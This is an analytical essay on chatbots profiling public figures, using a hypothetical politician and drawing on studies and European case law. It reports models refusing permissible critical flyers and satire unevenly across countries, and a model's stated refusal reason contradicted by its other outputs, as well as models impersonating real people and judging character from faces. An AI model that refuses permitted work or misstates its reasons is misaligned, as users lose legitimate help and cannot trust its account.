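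People who want something from Keller can also use a profile of her. A lobbyist who reads that she needs approval might begin by praising her last speech. A negotiator who reads that she avoids conflict might hold out longer. They can do this even if the profile is private. The Central Intelligence Agency's virtual foreign leaders show that governments see some value in this kind of preparation.

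*Multimodal AI-based visualization of strategic leaders' emotional dynamics* (Meng, 2025) is an unusually explicit example. It analyzes Donald Trump's announcement of a 125% tariff on China. Meng combined readings of his face in individual video frames with measurements of his voice and an analysis of his words, then used these to score several emotions from 0 to 5 and map what the paper calls "strategic emotional vulnerability". The paper also includes a "mind-reading simulation", an invented inner monologue for each of five frames.

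The purpose is to help other governments decide when to act. Meng recommends, for instance, that they release calming messages before a predicted emotional peak and make quiet diplomatic approaches when the charts suggest anxiety. These recommendations show what someone might want a profile for. But Meng studied a single event using public video, speeches and media reports, with no independent record of what the president was feeling, so the paper cannot establish that the readings were correct or that a government would gain anything by following them. A government that acted on a mistaken reading might provoke a confrontation it was trying to avoid.

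The evidence on impersonation is much better. *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2026) uses 520 answers given by 112 guests on *Question Time*, a BBC television programme on which politicians, journalists and others answer questions from the audience. For each answer, GPT-4 Turbo wrote an alternative in the same guest's name. The prompt contained the question, the first paragraph of the guest's Wikipedia article, and an instruction to mimic the guest in about 200 conversational words.

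The researchers then asked a representative sample of 948 British adults to rate the answers, without telling them that a model had written some of them. People who saw one answer at a time rated the model's answers as more authentic, relevant and coherent than the real ones. The effect size for authenticity was .55, on a scale where 0 means that neither kind of answer came out ahead and 1 means that every difference favored the model. It fell to .28 when people saw the two answers side by side. The raters gave lower authenticity ratings to real answers that the researchers had attached to the wrong guest, so they didn't simply believe everything.

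Many of the invented answers differed from what the guest had actually said. Raters judged the content to be different in 255 of the 520 pairs. The researchers read 50 of those pairs closely and found that the model had taken a different position from the guest in 13. If the same proportion holds for the rest, the share of all the answers that gave the guest a different position is:

(255 / 520) × (13 / 50) ≈ 13%

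So about one answer in eight attributed to a real person a view they had not expressed, although nobody had told the model to do that. Someone who wanted to mislead voters could tell the model which view to attribute, but Herbold and colleagues did not test that case.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the guests, who were speaking live and under pressure while the model produced tidy prose. A written transcript also removes the voice and face that might give an imitation away. The study's relevance to profiles is also limited because the prompt included no psychological profile. A summary of the guest's career was enough, together with whatever GPT-4 Turbo had learned about the guest in training. Impersonating Keller in writing may therefore be easy without any account of her personality, and it is an open question whether a profile would make the imitation more convincing.

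### Repetition

A claim can spread beyond the chat it came from. Suppose a blogger asks for a profile of Keller and pastes "colleagues find her cold" into an article. A chatbot with web search later retrieves the article and repeats the claim with a link. A journalist who finds both may count them as two sources. Later still, a developer includes the article in training data, and the next model associates "cold" with Keller's name even without a search. Deleting the original chat at that point would not remove the claim from the article or the model.

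Cao and Kosinski describe a similar self-amplifying loop among people, in which one person's perception of someone shapes other people's perceptions. They mention it as background and don't measure it. A simple calculation shows when a loop through language models would matter most.

Suppose that 30% of what people write about Keller calls her cold. Suppose also that a chatbot exaggerates a little, using the word 1.3 times as often as its training text does. Let m be the share of the training text about Keller that an earlier version of the chatbot wrote. Each time the developer retrains the model, the share of text that calls her cold becomes:

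new share = (1 − m) × 30% + m × 1.3 × old share

After many rounds the share settles at:

final share = (1 − m) × 30% / (1 − 1.3m)

If a tenth of the text came from the chatbot, the share would settle at about 31%, so the loop would have little effect. If half did, the share would reach about 43%. If the chatbot did not exaggerate, the share would stay at 30% in both cases, but the claim would appear on many more pages and so look better supported.

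These numbers are invented. Developers also filter their training text, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of the material on a given politician came from a model. But the example shows why politicians who get less coverage could be more affected. People write so much about a prime minister that model-generated text may remain a small part of the total, whereas a few dozen automated web pages could outnumber all the articles journalists have written about Keller.

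### Having no chance to answer

Even if a stranger asks about Keller, reads an accurate and rather flattering profile, and tells nobody, one could still argue that someone has wronged her.

The argument is that people are entitled to some part in how others explain them. Keller would say that she voted against a rail subsidy because the figures didn't add up. A profile that attributes the vote to a need for approval replaces her reason with a psychological cause, without giving her a chance to object. A journalist would normally ring her office first. Supporters of this view can point to other acts that seem wrong even when they have no consequences. Most people, for example, think it wrong to read someone's diary in secret, even if the diarist never finds out and suffers no loss.

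The comparison with a diary is also the weak point, because a diary is private, while the profile may draw only on speeches and newspaper articles. People constantly form opinions about each other from what they see in public, without asking permission. If each unspoken opinion wronged its subject, people could not avoid wronging each other in ordinary social life.

A defender could reply that a chatbot company goes beyond holding an opinion, because it supplies written assessments of named people to anyone who asks. This difference matters, but it doesn't make every assessment wrongful. The complaint seems strongest for assessments of motives and mental health, where Keller's own account is an important part of the evidence. It is much weaker for behavior anyone can observe, such as her habit of interrupting witnesses.

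Participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues wanted to correct or withdraw inferences that misrepresented them and to restrict the use of accurate ones. The study's tool displayed the messages behind each inference, which helped participants see where it had gone wrong. One participant, about whom the tool had drawn a general conclusion from a single request, wanted to be able to reply, "chat, you're wrong." Keller sees neither the inference nor its basis. However, the participants' wish to reply doesn't prove that people have a moral right to do so.

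### Uneven treatment

These harms may not fall equally on everyone. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) found that chatbots criticize Western leaders more readily than authoritarian ones. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about content on its platforms. In March 2026 it tested ten models from six companies, including Meta, with requests about leaders and institutions in ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States either have no such laws or rarely enforce them.

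The models refused 34% of requests for critical protest flyers and satirical limericks about places with restrictive laws, compared with 14% for places with permissive ones. The Board sent its requests from Australia, so the restrictive laws did not apply to the user. The Board could not determine why the refusal rates differed. Taiwan's result is hard to explain by local law alone, since Taiwan protects free speech and still had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places.

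A model can refuse to criticize a government without giving a favorable opinion of it. When the Board asked for yes-or-no opinions, the models declined 41% of the time for both permissive and restrictive governments. When they did answer, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments, and they showed no significant difference on whether a leader or institution had done a good job. They were less likely to agree that there were good reasons to protest against the restrictive governments, but they often cited the danger to protesters. The research therefore doesn't show that chatbots judge Western leaders more harshly. It does suggest that a user might get a hostile sketch of Keller more easily than one of a minister in a country that punishes such criticism, although this is an extrapolation because the Board did not ask for character profiles.

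Appearance is another source of unequal treatment. Many chatbots accept images, so a user could attach Keller's official portrait to the question. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* (Lehr, Lothe and Banaji, 2026) tested how models judge character from a face alone. It reports 13 experiments with four models and nearly 8,000 trials, most of which showed a pair of faces and asked which person had more of some quality. The human faces varied in features that people associate with competence or trustworthiness. They were computer-generated and didn't show real people, so the questions about them had no correct answer.

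Lehr and colleagues found that in 88% of trials GPT-4o chose the face that people tend to see as more competent, and in 73% the face they tend to see as more trustworthy. When asked which person was more likely to be a serial killer, to be arrested for human trafficking or to run a Ponzi scheme, it picked the less trustworthy-looking face 69% of the time. More advanced models did not do better. When asked whom to hire as a university president, whose startup to fund and who should manage retirement savings, GPT-5 chose the more competent-looking person in 97% of trials, compared with 75% for GPT-4o.

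Lehr and colleagues made the models pick one of two faces and told them to rely on their instincts when uncertain. They also dropped the questions about crime that GPT-4o would not answer. None of the faces belonged to a public figure, whose name would bring in many other associations. Despite these limitations, the results are a reason not to include a photograph in a request for a profile. According to research that the paper cites, judgments of character from faces have little or no basis in reality, yet they influence votes and criminal sentences. The faces that people rate as competent also tend to look more masculine, so the researchers suspect, but did not directly test, that this bias could put women at a disadvantage.

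### Does one more profile add much?

Well-known people already live with constant judgment. Newspapers print thousands of columns about a prime minister, comedians imitate her, and pollsters ask the public whether she is honest. A chatbot's answer draws largely on the same opinions, so one more judgment seems unlikely to do much damage. It might even help, because a model that reflects average opinion is likely to be milder than her worst critic.

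This objection is largely right for the most famous people and for ordinary trait claims. It is weaker for diagnoses and private facts, where one new claim can matter a great deal however much has already been published. It also treats a chatbot as one more commentator, but a single chatbot may answer the same question for a very large number of people.

The difference is that commentators make different mistakes. Suppose that every judgment of a politician's warmth is equally prone to error, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors in any two judgments. If someone averages n judgments, the variance of the error (its average squared size, if the errors lean neither way overall) shrinks to this fraction of its original value:

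ρ + (1 − ρ) / n

Suppose 100 columnists rate the same person and read each other a little, so the correlation between their errors is 0.2. Averaging their ratings leaves about 21% of the error variance of a single rating, so most of the error cancels out. With 100 answers from the same chatbot, the correlation might be 0.95, and averaging would leave about 95% of the variance. Hardly any of the error would cancel, and 100 readers would come away with much the same mistake. Both correlations are made up, but a chatbot that gives nearly the same ratings every time must also repeat most of its errors.

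Lehr and colleagues estimate that people would choose the more competent-looking of two faces about 63% of the time, compared with 88% for GPT-4o. They derived the human figure from ratings in an earlier study, so they present this as a demonstration, not a precise comparison. If these figures are right, about 37 of every 100 people would still choose the candidate who looks less competent, but only about 12 of every 100 answers from GPT-4o would.

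Readers may also trust a chatbot more than a columnist because it seems to have no side. None of these experiments tested this, but the Oversight Board found that a chatbot can appear even-handed when it is not. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for protest flyers about Xi Jinping, sometimes explaining that it did not make such flyers against any political leader. Yet it produced all five requested flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles. A user who saw only a refusal would have thought the rule applied to every leader. The Board warns that a model's stated reasons are not a reliable account of why it gave an answer.

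The objection is weakest for people like Keller. A chatbot's answer may be the only description of her character that a voter ever reads, whereas a voter who asks about the prime minister has already heard many other opinions. Far fewer people will ask about Keller, which limits the damage, but those who do are more likely to have a decision to make, such as whether to hire her, interview her or put her on a candidate list.

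Cao and Kosinski point out that their method could be extended to someone absent from the training data, using a short text that describes the person. It could therefore profile even people with no established reputation. The winner of a television baking contest, for example, might have a few weeks of press coverage and no press office. If a chatbot inferred the winner's personality from one bad-tempered episode, readers would have little else to compare the profile with.

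## Does being a public figure make profiling acceptable?

Many people would be uneasy about a psychological profile of their neighbor but see nothing wrong with one of a prime minister. Defenders of such profiles usually argue that public figures have accepted scrutiny, that the material about them is already public, and that other people need to judge their character. Each of these reasons justifies some claims about some people, but even together they don't justify everything a chatbot might write about Anna Keller.

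### Degrees of public status

Keller is only one kind of public figure. Others might include an Olympic sprinter, the chief executive of a listed railway company, and a bus driver whose crash led the national news for a week. In 1998 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe defined public figures as people who hold public office or use public resources and, more broadly, everyone who plays a role in public life, including in politics, the economy and sport. The sprinter and the chief executive easily meet this definition. The bus driver meets it only if a week of news coverage counts as a role in public life.

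The European Court of Human Rights' *Right to private life protecting or limiting the role of “public watchdogs”* (2025) summarizes how the Court, which hears complaints against European states, has treated public figures under the European Convention on Human Rights. The Court counts people as public figures if they have entered the public arena through their acts or even their position, and expects them to tolerate more criticism than private individuals.

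Public figures still have some protection. German courts used to treat some people as public figures "par excellence", who had to tolerate press photographs of their daily lives even when these were unrelated to official duties. The Open Society Justice Initiative's *Balancing Privacy and Public Interest on the Slopes of St. Moritz* describes how Princess Caroline of Monaco (Caroline von Hannover) challenged this approach. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the German distinction between public figures "par excellence" and "relatively" public ones did not protect her private life effectively. German courts then began to ask whether the public had a legitimate interest in seeing each picture. Applying the same approach to a profile of Keller would mean asking whether the public has a legitimate interest in each claim about her, instead of asking only how famous she is.

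### Accepting scrutiny

Keller chose to stand for parliament. She knew that journalists would examine her record and opponents would attack her, and in return she received a salary, a platform and some power over other people's lives. She can resign. It seems unfair for her to enjoy the benefits of office but refuse the scrutiny that comes with them. The Court reasoned similarly in Lingens v. Austria (1986), stating that a politician "inevitably and knowingly lays himself open to close scrutiny" of every word and deed (quoted in McGonagle, 2026, *New judgment shows “the spirit of Lingens” lives on*).

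But accepting scrutiny of what she says and does in public does not mean that Keller has agreed to let strangers guess at her medical history.

It is also hard to work out what Keller accepted without arguing in a circle. If anyone who enters politics accepts whatever politicians currently have to put up with, then any intrusion becomes acceptable once enough people practice it, and she would have "consented" to chatbot profiles simply because chatbots had become popular. To avoid this result, a defender has to explain which kinds of scrutiny are reasonable, and the appeal to consent then adds little to that explanation.

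If candidates for office had to accept speculation about their mental health, people with a history of mental illness would have a strong reason not to stand.

The European Court of Human Rights held in Dupate v. Latvia (2020) that people who give interviews about their private lives do not give up their right to privacy. But past openness can reduce their protection. In Axel Springer v. Germany (2012), the Court found that a television actor could expect less privacy because he had revealed details of his private life in several interviews. If Keller had spoken publicly about having therapy, she would have less reason to complain about comments on that subject, but she could still object to guesses about her religion.

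Implied consent therefore covers claims about how Keller argues, negotiates and treats witnesses. It covers the sprinter's conduct in competition, and perhaps her rudeness to officials, but not her grief for a parent. The chief executive has accepted judgments of his decisions and of how he treats his staff, though mostly from shareholders, employees and the business press. The bus driver did not accept any such judgments by going to work, so a profile of him would need some other justification.

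### Using what is already public

Keller's speeches, posts and votes are public. A voter could read them all and conclude that she is stubborn, and nobody would accuse the voter of invading her privacy. If every fact is public and anyone may reason about it, it is hard to see why it would be wrong for a chatbot to reach the same conclusion faster. Banning the conclusion would come close to banning people from thinking about what they have read.

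This argument works well when the conclusion stays close to the material. It is much weaker when small public facts combine into a private one, which privacy scholars call the aggregation problem. Suppose Keller's party reported in January that she had withdrawn from two events, a colleague told a local newspaper that she looked tired, and her followers can see that she posts half as often as usual. None of these facts is secret or particularly revealing on its own.

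Now suppose that 5% of people in her position have depression at any given time, so the odds are 1 to 19. Suppose also that each of the three facts is three times as common among people with depression as among people without it. If the facts are independent of one another within each group, each one multiplies the odds by three:

(1 / 19) × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 / 19

The probability is then:

27 / (27 + 19) ≈ 59%

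Three unremarkable facts have raised the estimate from 5% to 59%. Nobody had published this conclusion, so if it is right, someone has uncovered a fact that Keller kept to herself.

The calculation can also go badly wrong when the facts share a cause. Keller may be caring for a sick parent, which would explain the canceled events, the tiredness and the silence. If such causes usually make the three facts occur together, the second and third add almost nothing to the first, and the odds are about 3 to 19, or a probability of about 14%. These numbers are invented, but a chatbot that treats overlapping clues as separate evidence will be far too confident, and the reader will have trouble noticing because every fact it mentions is true.

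A different objection comes from contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's account of privacy. On this view, a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting it came from, whether or not the information was secret. Describing a flow means specifying whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is and the terms on which it passes. A patient who tells a doctor about insomnia expects the doctor to tell a specialist but not the patient's employer. Telling the employer would pass on the same information, but to a different recipient and on different terms.

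Politicians speak in parliament so that the public can judge them, and a profile of Keller's debating style therefore mostly respects the norms of that setting. But suppose she once told an audience at a hospice fundraiser about her sleepless nights after her father's death, and a local newspaper printed the remark. If a chatbot uses the remark years later to tell a party official that she is emotionally unstable, the chatbot has changed its recipient, purpose and meaning. Contextual integrity explains why this seems wrong even though anyone could have found the article.

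In *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) argue that language models violate contextual integrity by reusing data outside the context in which people shared it. They also argue that combining data from different areas of life makes profiling increasingly detailed.

The theory is less helpful when people disagree about the norms, as they do about chatbots. Existing norms can also be bad. Reporters in some countries once kept quiet about politicians' drinking out of courtesy, and voters were arguably worse off for it. Nissenbaum responds by asking whether a new flow of information serves the purposes of the setting. In politics, one purpose is to let voters hold their representatives to account, which favors a profile of how Keller treats witnesses over one of how she grieves. But the theory then depends on a judgment about the public interest.

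It can be hard to establish whether a model's claim was already public. Staufer and colleagues tested eight models on 100 public figures with extensive Wikipedia coverage and 100 invented names. The models that companies offer through an online interface reproduced attributes such as religion, party membership and sexual orientation for the public figures, often with more than 80% accuracy. Much of this information was probably in the training data. But Staufer and colleagues point out that a correct answer is not enough to determine whether the model memorized a record, inferred the attribute from other cues or guessed what is common in the population. A company that defends a statement about Keller's religion as public knowledge may therefore be unable to confirm this from the output.

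In two further studies by the same team, 303 adults from the European Union checked what GPT-4o associated with their own names. They did not consider 87% of the outputs privacy violations, but 72% of participants wanted to be able to erase or correct the outputs. People can evidently want control over information even when they don't think it violates their privacy. The participants were not public figures, and they mostly chose to check mild attributes such as hair color.

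The Court has also given some weight to aggregation. According to the European Court of Human Rights' summary of M.L. and W.W. v. Germany (2018), the judges distinguished the original publisher of a story from a search engine. Publishing is at the heart of what freedom of expression protects, while a search engine's main purpose is to help users find all the available information about someone and create a profile. The outcome of a request to delete material could therefore depend on which of them receives it. Like a search engine, a chatbot that profiles Keller brings together information about a person, but it also writes new sentences, and the Court was not considering chatbots.

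The passage of time also matters, especially for the bus driver. Hurbain v. Belgium (2023) concerned a newspaper's online archive, which still named a motorist responsible for a fatal road accident in 1994. The Court accepted that a state may order a newspaper to remove personal details from an archived article if they no longer have topical, historical or scientific interest and could seriously harm the person's reputation. A name-based profile could repeat such details long after the newspaper removed them, because the model may have learned them from an earlier copy.

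The argument that the information is already public supports a summary of the sprinter's results and her own remarks about nerves before a race. It gives much less support for inferring an eating disorder from her weight, injuries and missed competitions. For the chief executive, it covers what he has said at shareholder meetings but not a guess about his marriage based on when he sold shares. It justifies repeating what reporters established about the bus driver's crash while the crash remains news, but not searching his old posts for signs of recklessness.

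### Judging character

Voters elect a person as well as a program, and that person may have to deal with a pandemic or bank failure that no manifesto covered. Voters therefore have good reason to ask how a candidate takes advice, handles pressure and treats opponents. Investors have similar reasons to ask about a chief executive, whose mistakes can leave thousands of people without jobs or savings. Politicians and executives also employ professionals to make them look good, and independent judgments of their character give the public something to compare with that image.

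Political psychologists have found some evidence that leaders' personalities matter to their followers. In *Ripping the public apart?*, Nai, Ferreira Da Silva and colleagues (2026) studied 91 leading candidates in 40 national elections. Academic experts on each country rated the candidates on the Big Five and the Dark Triad, without the candidates' participation. The researchers combined these ratings with surveys of about 34,000 voters and measured how much more warmly voters felt toward their own party's leader than toward the others.

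Voters were no more polarized overall when their party's candidate scored high on the Dark Triad. Voters who were ideologically very close to such a candidate were more polarized, however, while more distant voters were less so. This is an association in survey data, so it can't establish that the candidates' personalities caused the hostility. The personality scores also rely on the perceptions of experts, who have political opinions of their own. Nai and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for the experts' ideology. They argue that there is no valid alternative for studying leaders on this scale, because it is unrealistic to expect so many top politicians to fill in questionnaires.

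The study gives reasonable support for letting researchers rate politicians without permission, but less for a chatbot's profile of Keller. The researchers were looking for a pattern across many elections, so an error about one candidate did limited damage. A reader of Keller's profile wants to know about her alone, and a false profile would leave that reader worse informed than no profile. The modest accuracy of most text-based ratings is therefore a serious weakness in the public-interest argument. Voters can often find better evidence, such as a recording of a committee hearing, which shows more about how Keller handles criticism than a score for emotional stability does.

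A claim must also have some bearing on the job. In Standard Verlags v. Austria (no. 2), decided in 2009, the Court upheld by five votes to two the compensation that Austrian courts had ordered a newspaper to pay for reporting rumors about the marriage of Austria's president. It agreed with those courts that a politician's health can be a matter of public concern, but that gossip about a marriage merely satisfies curiosity. It added that even public figures may expect protection against unfounded rumors about intimate matters. The two dissenting judges thought that the state of a president's marriage had some public interest, so the boundary is open to dispute.

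Politicians' health is sometimes open to discussion even when the facts are uncertain. In a case reported by the American Society of International Law, a member of the Turkish parliament commented on the prime minister's widely discussed health problems, and the hospital treating him sued her and won. In 2016 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the judgment had violated her freedom of expression.

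For Keller, the public-interest argument covers claims about her honesty, diligence, temper and willingness to listen. It covers claims about an illness only if there is good evidence that it affects her work. By the same argument, investors have a reason to ask whether the chief executive ignores warnings, and perhaps whether he is well enough to lead the company, but not whether he is religious. The sprinter has no power over the public, so the public has little need to know about her inner life, although it has a real interest in whether she has taken banned drugs.

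Passengers have an obvious interest in whether the bus driver was fit to drive. But investigators can examine him and obtain his medical records, and an outsider's guess doesn't help them. In Bédat v. Switzerland (2016), the European Court of Human Rights accepted a fine that a Swiss court had imposed on a journalist for an article about a motorist who had driven into pedestrians. The article discussed the motorist's mental health and drew on a confidential criminal investigation. The Court said that highly personal information about an accused person, including medical information, calls for the highest level of protection, and that this is especially important when the public does not otherwise know the person. The confidentiality of the investigation also counted against the journalist, so the case is not an exact parallel to a guess based on public material.

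### Biography, satire and journalism

A critic might reply that such caution would rule out some of the most valuable writing about public life. Biographers trace their subjects' ambitions to their childhoods. Cartoonists draw ministers as cowards, and columnists call them vain. Political psychologists rate the personalities of leaders they have never met. Psychiatrists have a professional rule against diagnosing public figures from afar, but historians have no such rule. If writers needed a politician's consent for every remark about character, the politicians with the most to hide would refuse, and the remaining profiles would mostly be flattering.

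The European Court of Human Rights has repeatedly protected this kind of writing. *Case of Tuşalp v. Turkey* (2012) concerned a columnist who wrote two fierce articles about Turkey's prime minister. In one, he called himself an amateur in psychology, said he suspected the prime minister had a mental illness, and wished him a quick recovery. Turkish courts ordered the columnist and his publisher to pay 5,000 lira plus interest for each article, partly because they thought nobody should make such an allegation about a prime minister.

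The Court ruled unanimously for the columnist. It considered his remarks provocative and inelegant, but found that most were value judgments about events the public already knew of. It also took his satirical style into account and noted that nothing in the file suggested any effect on the prime minister's career or private life. The Turkish courts had not tried to separate his factual claims from his opinions. The Court also thought the damages might deter other people from criticizing officials.

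The Court has taken the same approach in more recent cases. McGonagle describes Pešić v. Serbia (January 2026), in which the Court treated an activist's reference to a minister's "stupidity" as a value judgment. IPPT's *Photo politicians family next to Goebbels family in satirical section magazine* reports that the Court ruled for the Slovenian magazine Mladina and stressed that satire merits heightened protection.

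A general ban on profiles written without consent would be a mistake, because it would silence critics of powerful people and would be hard to draft without also banning most political biography. But biographers usually cite letters and interviews that reviewers can check, and they develop a claim over several chapters, so readers can judge whether the evidence supports it. A chatbot's answer often does neither, although some biographies are careless and a well-instructed chatbot can quote its evidence and state its doubts.

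In Mosley v. United Kingdom, the European Court of Human Rights declined to require newspapers to warn people before publishing intimate details about them, partly because a legal duty to do so might discourage legitimate reporting. A subject therefore need not always have a chance to answer first, though asking may still be good practice.

Legal protection for an article does not necessarily extend to every speculation in it. In Couderc and Hachette Filipacchi Associés v. France (2015), a magazine had revealed that a reigning prince had a child and speculated about his feelings. According to the legal database Lexploria, a French court considered that the whole article belonged to the most intimate sphere of emotional and family life. The European Court of Human Rights ruled for the magazine, mainly because a hereditary ruler's child is not a purely private matter. The magazine might have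 lost if it had only speculated about the prince's feelings, without reporting that he had a child.

### How the Court weighs privacy against expression

Article 8 of the Convention protects private life, including reputation when an attack on it is serious enough. Article 10 protects freedom of expression. Neither right automatically prevails. On February 7, 2012, in Von Hannover v. Germany (No. 2) and Axel Springer v. Germany, the Court set out the criteria it uses when the two rights conflict.

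In Von Hannover, Princess Caroline and her husband wanted to stop German magazines from reprinting a photograph of them on a skiing holiday. The article beside it discussed the illness of her father, Monaco's reigning prince, and how his family was behaving during it. German courts allowed this photograph but banned two others that served only to entertain. In Axel Springer, a newspaper publisher challenged a German ban on articles about a television actor's arrest and conviction for a drug offense.

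The first criterion is whether the publication contributes to a debate of general interest. The reigning prince's illness was a legitimate subject, and the Court accepted that the photograph supported the article to some degree. The articles about the actor were also of some general interest, because an arrest is a public fact. The second criterion is how well known the person is and what the report is about. The actor played a police superintendent in a popular series, which made his arrest more newsworthy. The Court rejected a lower court's view that he was not really a public figure.

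The Court also considers the person's past conduct toward the media, such as the actor's interviews. It asks how the publisher obtained the information and whether it is true. A journalist who reports on a matter of general interest must act in good faith and on an accurate factual basis. In Von Hannover, the Court asked whether photographers had used secrecy or harassment, and the couple had produced no evidence of either. The Court also considers the publication's content, form and consequences, including how widely it circulated. Axel Springer adds the severity of the sanction, since heavy damages can discourage other publishers.

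Both rulings favored the publishers. The Court found no violation of Article 8 in Von Hannover and a violation of Article 10 in Axel Springer. But the criteria have no fixed weights, and national courts have some room for judgment. If they have balanced the two rights properly, the Court needs strong reasons to replace their conclusion with its own, so in a close case it might accept either result.

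### Two claims about Keller

Suppose a chatbot claims that Keller handles criticism badly in office and that she probably has depression. No court appears to have ruled on a chatbot's profile of a politician, so the table is an interpretation of the press cases, not settled law.

| Criterion | "Handles criticism badly in office" | "Probably has depression" |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to public debate | Substantial, because it concerns how she does her job | Small, unless there is evidence that her work has suffered |
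| Public status and subject | An elected politician's official conduct | The health of a politician few people know |
| Prior conduct | She debates in parliament and posts most days | She has never discussed her health |
| Source and truth | Readers can check hearings and posts | A guess from indirect clues, which only medical evidence could settle |
| Content, form and consequences | Mild if the chatbot presents it as an opinion with examples | Likely to affect how people interpret everything else she does |
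| Severity of the sanction | Even modest damages could deter legitimate criticism | Removing one sentence would be a light sanction |

The claim about criticism would probably survive. It is mainly a value judgment, which nobody can prove true or false, but the Court still requires value judgments to have a sufficient factual basis. A chatbot could provide that by describing two hearings at which Keller cut off witnesses who disagreed with her. The claim would be weaker without examples, and weaker still with invented ones. It would also change if the chatbot added that she reacts this way because her parents never praised her, since that explanation goes well beyond anything her work in parliament reveals.

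The claim about depression would be much harder to defend, even though the Court in *Tuşalp* protected a columnist who speculated about a prime minister's mental health. That columnist was using mock concern to attack public conduct, and the prime minister was far more powerful than Keller. A chatbot that lists "probable depression" beside her committee memberships is presenting it as information about her health.

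The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Fürst-Pfeifer v. Austria* (2016) bears more directly on fitness for a role. It concerned a psychiatrist whom courts regularly appointed as an expert in child custody disputes. A newspaper published parts of an old psychological report about her. By four votes to three, the Court found that Austria had not violated her right to private life by rejecting her claim for compensation. The information was true, the article was balanced, and her reports could decide where a child lived. Austrian law also required court experts to be psychologically fit. The *Joint Dissenting Opinion of Judges Wojtyczek and Kūris* (2016) objected that the majority had in practice put freedom of expression above privacy, despite saying that the two rights deserve equal respect.

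Even on the majority's reasoning, Keller's position is stronger than the psychiatrist's. The newspaper had an expert's report whose contents nobody disputed, whereas the chatbot's profile is based on canceled events and a drop in posting. Keller's judgment matters to voters, but she casts one vote among hundreds and does not advise a judge on a particular family. The balance could shift if she missed votes for six months without explanation, or if she ran for prime minister. Journalists would then have good reason to ask whether she was well enough to serve, but they would still need better evidence of depression than a chatbot's guess.

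## Is a model's claim about someone's personality personal data, and who answers for it?

The European Court of Human Rights usually becomes involved after somebody has published something. The GDPR can apply earlier, because it covers the processing of personal data, which includes collecting, storing, using and disclosing them. It can therefore apply to a profile of Anna Keller that only one person ever reads. The first condition is that "Keller is narcissistic" counts as personal data.

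### The definition, phrase by phrase

Article 4(1) of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) covers "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The phrase "identified or identifiable natural person" is mostly easy to apply here. A natural person is a living human being, so the definition excludes claims about Keller's party or its long-dead founder. Keller's name and office identify her. A claim about "the transport committee member who voted against the rail subsidy" would count too, because the regulation's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at its front, include any means of identification that someone is reasonably likely to use.

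The leading case on the words "any information" and "relating to" is *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017). It was decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law and is separate from the European Court of Human Rights. Nowak was a trainee accountant who had failed the same exam four times and asked for his marked script. The accountants' institute refused, and Ireland's data protection commissioner declined to investigate.

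The CJEU ruled that both Nowak's exam answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. It held that "any information" in the definition of personal data includes opinions and assessments, if their content, purpose or effect links them to the person. "Keller is narcissistic" seems to meet all three criteria, though one would be enough. Its content describes her character, a user who asks for it wants to evaluate her, and it could keep her off a candidate list. The case concerned the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced, but the key words of the definition are the same.

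A claim does not have to be true to be personal data. Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) point out in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* that even partly incorrect information can qualify. If only true claims counted, the people with the most reason to complain would have no protection. One sentence can also relate to several people, so "Keller bullies her deputy" would be personal data about both Keller and the deputy.

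In YS and Others (2014), the CJEU limited what counts as personal data. Three people who had applied for Dutch residence permits wanted to see the internal minutes in which officials assessed their cases. The CJEU held that facts about the applicants in those minutes, such as their nationality and religion, were personal data, but that the legal analysis was not. The analysis was at most information about how the authority had applied the law to an applicant's situation, and applicants could not check it for accuracy and have it corrected as they could the facts.

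A personality profile of Keller is much closer to an examiner's opinion of a candidate than to the legal analysis in YS, although a chatbot company might argue that it too is just an analysis, and one she cannot check. The profile describes Keller herself, whereas the Dutch officials were deciding what the law required. YS still has some effect. A chatbot's general explanation of narcissism does not become Keller's personal data by appearing under her name, just as the exam questions were not Nowak's personal data. Reasoning that connects a general claim to Keller is harder to classify, such as a rule of thumb that people who interrupt witnesses are disagreeable, applied to two of her hearings.

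The texts used to write a profile are usually personal data too. According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), a personal opinion is necessarily closely linked to the person who expresses it. Keller's posts about rail freight therefore relate to her even when they mention nobody.

### Does one answer count as profiling?

Article 4(4) defines profiling as any automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone. Its examples include analyzing or predicting a person's health, interests, reliability or behavior. The definition does not require a permanent file, a minimum number of questions or a decision based on the evaluation.

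A single answer to "Is Anna Keller narcissistic?" seems to meet this definition. A machine produces the answer, the prompt contains her name, and the result evaluates her. An answer to "Which committee does Keller sit on?" also involves personal data but doesn't evaluate her. An answer that only summarizes newspaper articles calling her combative is harder to classify. The company could argue that the journalists did the evaluating, which is reasonable if the chatbot attributes each description to its source, but much less so if it combines them into its own assessment.

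A model's answer can count as profiling and still be legal. The strictest rules, in Article 22, apply to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A party official who reads the profile and then chooses between candidates probably has not made such a decision, unless the reading was a formality and the official simply followed the score.

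### The answer and the weights

Regulators agree that a chatbot's answer about Keller can be personal data, but they disagree about whether the model weights that produced it are too. If the weights are personal data, then storing the model or giving someone a copy counts as processing personal data, even if nobody ever asks about her.

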